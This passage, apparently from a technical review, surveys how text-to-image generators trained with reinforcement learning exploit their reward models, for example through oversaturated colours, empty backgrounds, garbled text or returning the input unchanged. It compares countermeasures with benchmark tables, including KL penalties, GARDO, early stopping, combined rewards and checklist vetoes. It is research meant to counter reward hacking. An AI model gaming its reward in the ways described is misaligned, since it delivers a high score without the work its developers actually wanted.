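| Object check (GenEval) | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
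| Object check (GenEval) | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Correct text | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Correct text | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the object check, the penalty prevented nearly all of the loss in quality without lowering the final reward. With PickScore, quality held up even without the penalty, but the images converged on one style, which the penalty also prevented. We can't tell from these scores whether the penalty prevents extra limbs, because DeQA did no better than guessing when Hong and colleagues tested it on malformed objects.

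The penalty slows training. Liu and colleagues had to train longer with it, and some prompts still led to reward hacking. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured the slowdown by giving every run the same number of steps. The table shows its results for the same generator after 2,000 steps with the object check as the reward. Diversity measures how much the images for one prompt differ from each other.

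| Training method | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, no penalty, no division by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| GRPO, penalty (β = 0.01), no division by the standard deviation | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

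The penalty lowered GenEval from 0.94 to 0.81, but diversity returned to about its original level and HPSv3 ended up above its original level. With correct text as the reward, the penalty lowered the text score from 0.92 to 0.86 after 600 steps.

The penalty can also cancel most of the improvement from training. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), training Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore raised the score from 21.70 to 22.82 without a penalty but only to 21.84 with one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the penalty lowered PickScore by just 0.1 points, so the loss depends heavily on the penalty's weight and the length of training. Mao and colleagues found the weight hard to set, because a large one blocks the improvement and a small one doesn't prevent hacking.

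A strong penalty also makes it harder to learn things the original model can't do. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects. Accuracy rose from 28% to 77% without a penalty, to 56% with β = 0.01 and to 41% with β = 0.04.

Liang and colleagues doubt that the penalty does more than slow training. In their experiments, runs with and without it showed similar hacking at similar rewards, though they judged this by looking at images and give no figures. Liu and colleagues' results contradict this claim, at least for Flow-GRPO, because their two runs with the object check reached the same final reward but produced images of very different quality.

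The penalty's effect also depends on how it is weighted across timesteps. Flow-GRPO multiplies the squared difference in predicted velocities by a factor that, with its noise schedule and equal steps, is proportional to (1 − t)/t. The same change in velocity is therefore penalized 81 times as heavily at t = 0.1, where the image is nearly clean, as at t = 0.9, where it is mostly noise. *UniGRPO* (2026) compared this standard penalty with the squared difference alone. With the standard penalty, grid-like patterns appeared in the images by step 250, even though the penalty was strong enough to lower the training reward considerably. The unweighted version gave the best balance between reward and image quality.

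Small penalties have also helped with other methods. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a penalty weight of 0.001 reduced early hacking of preference rewards such as PickScore when FLUX.2-klein-base-9B trained on several rewards at once. The penalty slightly improved the final GenEval 2 score and didn't lower any of the final rewards. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) trained on the object check with a weight of 0.01, which improved most scores that weren't part of the reward. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) added an adaptive penalty to DiffusionNFT and got fewer blank white backgrounds while the reward stayed high.

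### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, applies the penalty only where the reward looks untrustworthy. It ranks every image in a batch by the training reward and by two other scorers, the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image's uncertainty is

share of the batch it beats on the training reward − average share it beats on the other two

Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on correct text, but only 30% on the Aesthetic Score and 40% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.95 minus the average of the other two, 0.35, which gives 0.60. This suggests that its high text score came at the expense of the qualities the other two scores measure. The penalty applies only to the roughly 10% of images with the highest uncertainty, so the policy can learn freely from the rest.

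GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy whenever the two have drifted too far apart, or after a fixed number of steps. This keeps the penalty from blocking further progress, but the penalty then limits only how fast the policy changes, not how far it can end up from the original model. To preserve variety, the method multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from the most similar image in its group. It leaves negative advantages unchanged so that bad images aren't rewarded for being unusual.

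In the table above, GARDO reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty and kept most of the original quality, though HPSv3 fell slightly, from 9.70 to 9.27. HPSv3 and PickScore are fairer measures of quality than the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, because GARDO uses the latter two to choose which images to penalise. The method depends on those two scorers disagreeing with the reward. If all three score a faulty image highly, the estimated uncertainty is low and the image is not penalised.

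### Early stopping

Quality often rises before it falls, so a developer can save the policy at intervals and keep the best version. This shortens training, but it gives up some reward and requires a measure of quality other than the reward itself. In He and colleagues' text training with GARDO, for example, the text score rose from 0.92 after 600 steps to 0.96 after 1,400 steps, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

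Stopping early can't help if the policy was never better than the original model. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev for 150 rounds with PickScore as the only reward. Every 30 rounds, they used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare the policy's images with the original model's for 1,000 prompts. The policy already lost more often than it won at round 30, and the best version won only 46% of the comparisons.

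### Changing the advantage

Dividing a group's rewards by their standard deviation enlarges tiny differences in score, so the simplest remedy is to leave out the division. He et al. found that this helps only a little. It raised the HPSv3 score from 6.73 to 6.91, still below the untrained generator's 9.70.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* goes further and shrinks small differences relative to large ones. If Δr is an image's reward minus the group average, its advantage becomes

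A = sign(Δr) × |Δr|^(1 + γ)

where γ is a positive constant. Take one group with rewards of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and another with 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. The usual formula gives both groups the same advantages, from −1.34 to +1.34. Without the division, the advantages in the first group are ten times as large as in the second. With γ = 1 they are 100 times as large, so the second group, whose differences may be noise, hardly affects the policy. The method then divides all advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This keeps the updates at a workable size and preserves the contrast between groups.

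The paper compared this with DanceGRPO, using a combination of HPS-v2.1 and CLIPScore as the reward.

| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.66 | 61.08 | 69.22 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.54 | 60.64 | 65.72 |
| Super-linear advantages | 0.67 | 62.60 | 68.32 |

The new advantages prevented the large drop on GenEval, but the trained model was only slightly better than the untrained one, and it was worse on long prompts. The paper suggests this is because the training prompts were mostly short. On short prompts, the text-rendering score still fell from 37.64 to 28.16 with either method. The comparison relies on automatic judges, and it changes the exponent and the normalisation together, so it doesn't show how much the exponent contributes.

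The formula relies on large leads in reward being more trustworthy than small ones. That is reasonable when errors are random noise but wrong when there is a serious exploit. In the earlier example of 12 edits, the worst edit received a 25 by mistake while the others scored between 14 and 15. Its deviation from the average is 7 times the next largest, so with γ = 1 its advantage would be 49 times the next largest in magnitude. GARDO instead treats an unusually high reward as suspicious unless other scorers agree. Which approach is better depends on whether a reward model's errors are mostly small and random or occasionally very large. Converting scores to win rates, as in Pref-GRPO, avoids the problem of very large errors by capping the effect of any one score.

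### Combining rewards

Adding a second reward helps if exploiting the first one lowers the second. For example, an object check doesn't penalise an empty background, but a preference model usually does. Liang and colleagues found that training with both gave richer scenes that still contained the requested objects. This only delayed the hacking, and with enough training the model could still come to rely on shortcuts, so they recommend early stopping even with several rewards.

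Combining rewards also slows progress on each one. The method of Liang and colleagues scored 0.98 on GenEval when that was the only reward, but 0.92 when CLIP and HPSv2.1 were added. Its HPSv2.1 score was 0.36 when trained on that reward alone and 0.31 with all three. GRPO's GenEval score fell further, from 0.96 to 0.77. Part of the loss comes from dividing the same number of iterations among three sets of prompts.

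How rewards are combined can matter as much as which ones are chosen. Mao and colleagues trained on PickScore and a reward for correct text at the same time. The text score rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below its starting value. The policy may have improved only the reward that was easier to raise. In an extreme case, Zhao and colleagues found that an image editor trained on a weighted sum of rewards learned to return its input unchanged. Multiplying the scores instead avoided this.

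Extra rewards protect only against faults they can detect. Hong and colleagues combined a preference model with an object detector and still got oversaturated images and malformed objects, so they added ArtifactReward. Kim and Sim's flattening method instead makes a single reward harder to exploit through tiny changes to the image.

### Retraining the reward model during the run

A fixed reward model has the same weaknesses from beginning to end, so the policy has plenty of time to find them. Mao and colleagues retrain the reward model when this seems to be happening. They start with eight reference images per prompt from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator than the Stable Diffusion 3 model they are training. During the run, they compare PickScore's average for the policy's images with its average for the references. If the policy's images score higher, they take this as a sign of hacking and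 train the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to tell the two sets apart:

loss = −log R(reference image) − log(1 − R(policy's image))

R is the reward model's output, expressed as a probability. The loss is low when references score near 1 and the policy's images score near 0. Features that had inflated the policy's scores, such as oversaturated colour, now lower them, so the policy has to raise its scores in some other way.

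The resulting generator had a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 for ordinary Flow-GRPO. Twelve expert evaluators compared the two generators' images for 100 prompts and preferred the new one's image quality 70% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the Flow-GRPO model was apparently trained without a KL penalty. Some of PickScore's bias also remained. Against the untrained generator, the new one won 72.6% of comparisons on aesthetics but tended to lose on image quality.

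Mao and colleagues therefore also tried a reward without a preference model. They put a small classifier on top of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and trained it throughout the run to distinguish reference images from the policy's images. Evaluators preferred the resulting images to those from the generator before this training 72.4% of the time on aesthetics, and also favored them on quality and fit with the prompt. But the gains on specific skills were modest. The text score rose from 0.59 to 0.69, far below the 0.91 from training on text directly.

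This kind of retraining treats every reference image as good and every image from the policy as bad, including the policy's best ones. The reward therefore comes to measure how closely an image resembles Qwen-Image's output, and it can't reliably guide the policy beyond Qwen-Image's quality. Evaluators preferred the DINOv2 version to supervised fine-tuning in more than 70% of comparisons on both aesthetics and quality, so copying a stronger model doesn't explain all of the gain. *AdaGen* (2026) also updates a reward model alongside the policy, but uses real images as the good examples. Neither method has people label the policy's new images, which would be the most direct way to correct the reward model.

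### Preference votes with checklists

Ban and colleagues at Arena Intelligence, which runs the Arena leaderboard, combine most of these ideas. Their recipe is the most complete so far, and blind votes by users support it. They trained their preference model, the VLM Qwen3.6-27B with a scoring head, on about five million votes on images from more than 100 generators. During training, they made small random changes to each image's brightness, contrast and saturation and added a little noise, so that the score would depend less on such superficial features.

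On its own, this preference model was a poor reward because its score kept rising after the images had begun to get worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the policy's images as at least as attractive as the original model's throughout training, but worse at following the prompt, and this gap grew as training went on. The preference model gives one overall score, so a more attractive image can make up for a missing object.

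Two checklists counter this. The faithfulness checklist checks whether the image contains everything in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions in advance, about 18 for each of 10,000 training prompts, and Qwen3.6-27B answers them during training. The reward is the share of "yes" answers. Some questions depend on others. For example, if an image has no skulls, the question of whether the skulls are tiny automatically counts as "no".

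The constraint checklist is used to check that the image is free of things the user didn't want. For a logo with no background, the questions include whether the background is completely plain and whether the image is free of prominent objects or decoration that the prompt didn't request. Without this checklist, the generator tended to add objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. For example, when a prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

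Ban and colleagues trained a generator with these three rewards. Two exploits, garbled text and unrequested photorealism, recurred among its failures, so they built a detector for each. The text detector examines a single image. Photorealism is harder to judge from one image, so the second detector compares the generator's image with one from the original model and picks the one that looks more like a photograph. It compares each pair in both orders to avoid favouring whichever image comes first.

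### Normalisation, gates and the veto

The three rewards have different scales. If, for example, preference scores in a batch had a standard deviation of 3 and faithfulness scores had one of 0.1, faithfulness would hardly matter in a plain sum. Ban and colleagues therefore normalise each reward separately, subtracting its batch average and dividing by its standard deviation, and then weight all three equally.

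Gates switch a reward off for prompts where it doesn't apply. If a user asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, adding flowers is a reasonable choice, and the constraint checklist shouldn't penalize it. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the constraint reward applies only to the strict prompts, about 31% of the total. Two authors checked 400 labels by hand and agreed with 89.5% of them on whether the prompt was strict. The photorealism detector is also gated, because a photographic look is a fault only if the prompt asks for something else.

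The detectors act as a veto. If z is an image's normalised preference score, and v is 1 when a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the score that counts is

z − v × max(z, 0)

If an image contains garbled text, a z of +1.5 becomes 0 and a z of −0.5 stays unchanged. An image without garbled text keeps its z, so avoiding the exploit earns no bonus.

Adding the detector's output to the reward as a fourth term, instead of using it as a veto, would let the policy raise its reward by satisfying the detector without improving the image, for instance by leaving out text altogether. With the veto, a policy that fools the detector gets at most the preference score it would have had without the detector.

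The veto still pushes the policy away from the exploit, because training compares images for the same prompt. Suppose two images both have z = +1.5 and are equal on the checklists, but one has garbled text. The garbled image gets a reward of 0 and the clean one gets 1.5, so the policy moves towards the clean one. If both have z = −0.5, they get the same reward despite the garbled text. The veto therefore acts only on images that the preference model rates above average, where the exploit might have been rewarded.

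In the last stage, Ban and colleagues average the weights of two generators, one trained with the detectors and one without. The two generators often failed on different prompts. Out of 1,000 prompts, one clearly lost to the original model on 204 and the other on 234, but both lost on only 92.

### What each part contributes

The table shows how often each version of FLUX.2-dev beat the original in comparisons by Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. The margins of error are about 2.5 points.

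| Reward in training | Own preference model, Gemini | Own preference model, GPT | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| With gated constraints | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| With gated constraints and detectors | 63.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

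Combining preference and faithfulness rewards brought a large gain in three of the four columns. Neither works alone. A generator trained only on the faithfulness checklist won 36.6% of the comparisons judged by Gemini, and its images lost detail and often the requested style. The full recipe also raised the win rate from 46.1% to 62.6% when the preference model was PickScore, a small public model from 2023. That 16.5-point gain is much larger than the 3.4 points gained by replacing PickScore with the model trained on five million votes.

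The evidence for the constraint checklist is mixed. The checklist added 5.3 points in one column and 7.4 in another, but less than half a point in the other two. Ban and colleagues credit it with gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points over preference and faithfulness, but those figures match the results for the final, averaged generator.

The detectors didn't raise the overall win rate, but clean text decided 9% of the generator's wins instead of 3%. Their main benefit may be that they produce a different generator to average with. With the company's own preference model, averaging two versions from the same run gave 64.4%, and averaging versions from two recipes gave 66.0%, a difference within the margin of error. With PickScore the difference was larger, 56.1% against 62.6%.

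Other experiments changed one design choice at a time, with Gemini as the judge:

| Design choice | Own preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on every prompt | 60.5 | 52.0 |
| Constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2 | 58.1 |
| Detectors on every prompt | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| Detectors only where the fault applies | 63.5 | 57.1 |
| Detectors as an added term | 52.6 | 41.9 |
| Detectors as a veto | 63.5 | 57.1 |

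Using detectors as a veto beat using them as an added term by 11 and 15 points, far outside the margins of error. This is good evidence that developers who use detectors should use them as a veto. However, a recipe without detectors did just as well as the veto, so these results aren't evidence that detectors improve on it.

Training the preference model on more votes improved the generator, but with diminishing returns. The generator won 53.7% of the comparisons with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000, and 64.2% with the full set.

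Each version ran only once, and the win rates are for the best of five saved checkpoints, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts used to measure those rates. On 791 prompts not used in that choice, the final generator's win rate was 60.1%, down from 66.0%. Ban and colleagues attribute the drop to simpler prompts, but choosing the best checkpoint may explain some of it. They also kept a small KL penalty throughout, so the recipe supplements the older restraints rather than replacing them.

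The detectors catch only exploits that someone has already noticed. Once garbled text no longer raises its reward, a policy may learn another exploit, and the developers would have to examine its failures again. The same VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, answers the checklists, runs the detectors and forms the base of the preference model, so a fault that it fails to detect may get past all of them.

### Blind votes on the Arena leaderboard

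Arena users' blind votes are the clearest evidence that the recipe improves images. The recipe raised FLUX.2-dev's Elo score from 1,133 to 1,202, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original model. The version without detectors or averaging reached 1,190, so preference, faithfulness and gated constraints produced most of the gain. The 12-point difference between the two versions is within the margin of error.

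Ideogram-4, a stronger generator, improved from 1,204 ± 4 to 1,224 ± 13, so the two ranges come close but don't overlap. The lead corresponds to winning about 53% of direct comparisons. This version used no detectors, veto or averaging, because Ban and colleagues had seen no clear exploits, but it needed an extra reward for correct text. Without the checklists, training on only the preference model and the text reward made the generator much worse than the original, and it won only 26.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini.

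The company that trained these generators also runs the leaderboard that ranks them. The votes are blind, so voters are unlikely to favour the company's models deliberately. But the votes that trained the preference model, the prompts used in training and the votes in the final test all come from users of the same site. If these users prefer dramatic lighting, the preference model learns to score it highly, the generator is trained to produce more of it, and its images then get more votes on the leaderboard. The higher ratings therefore show that Arena's users prefer the new images, but not that everyone who uses an image generator would.
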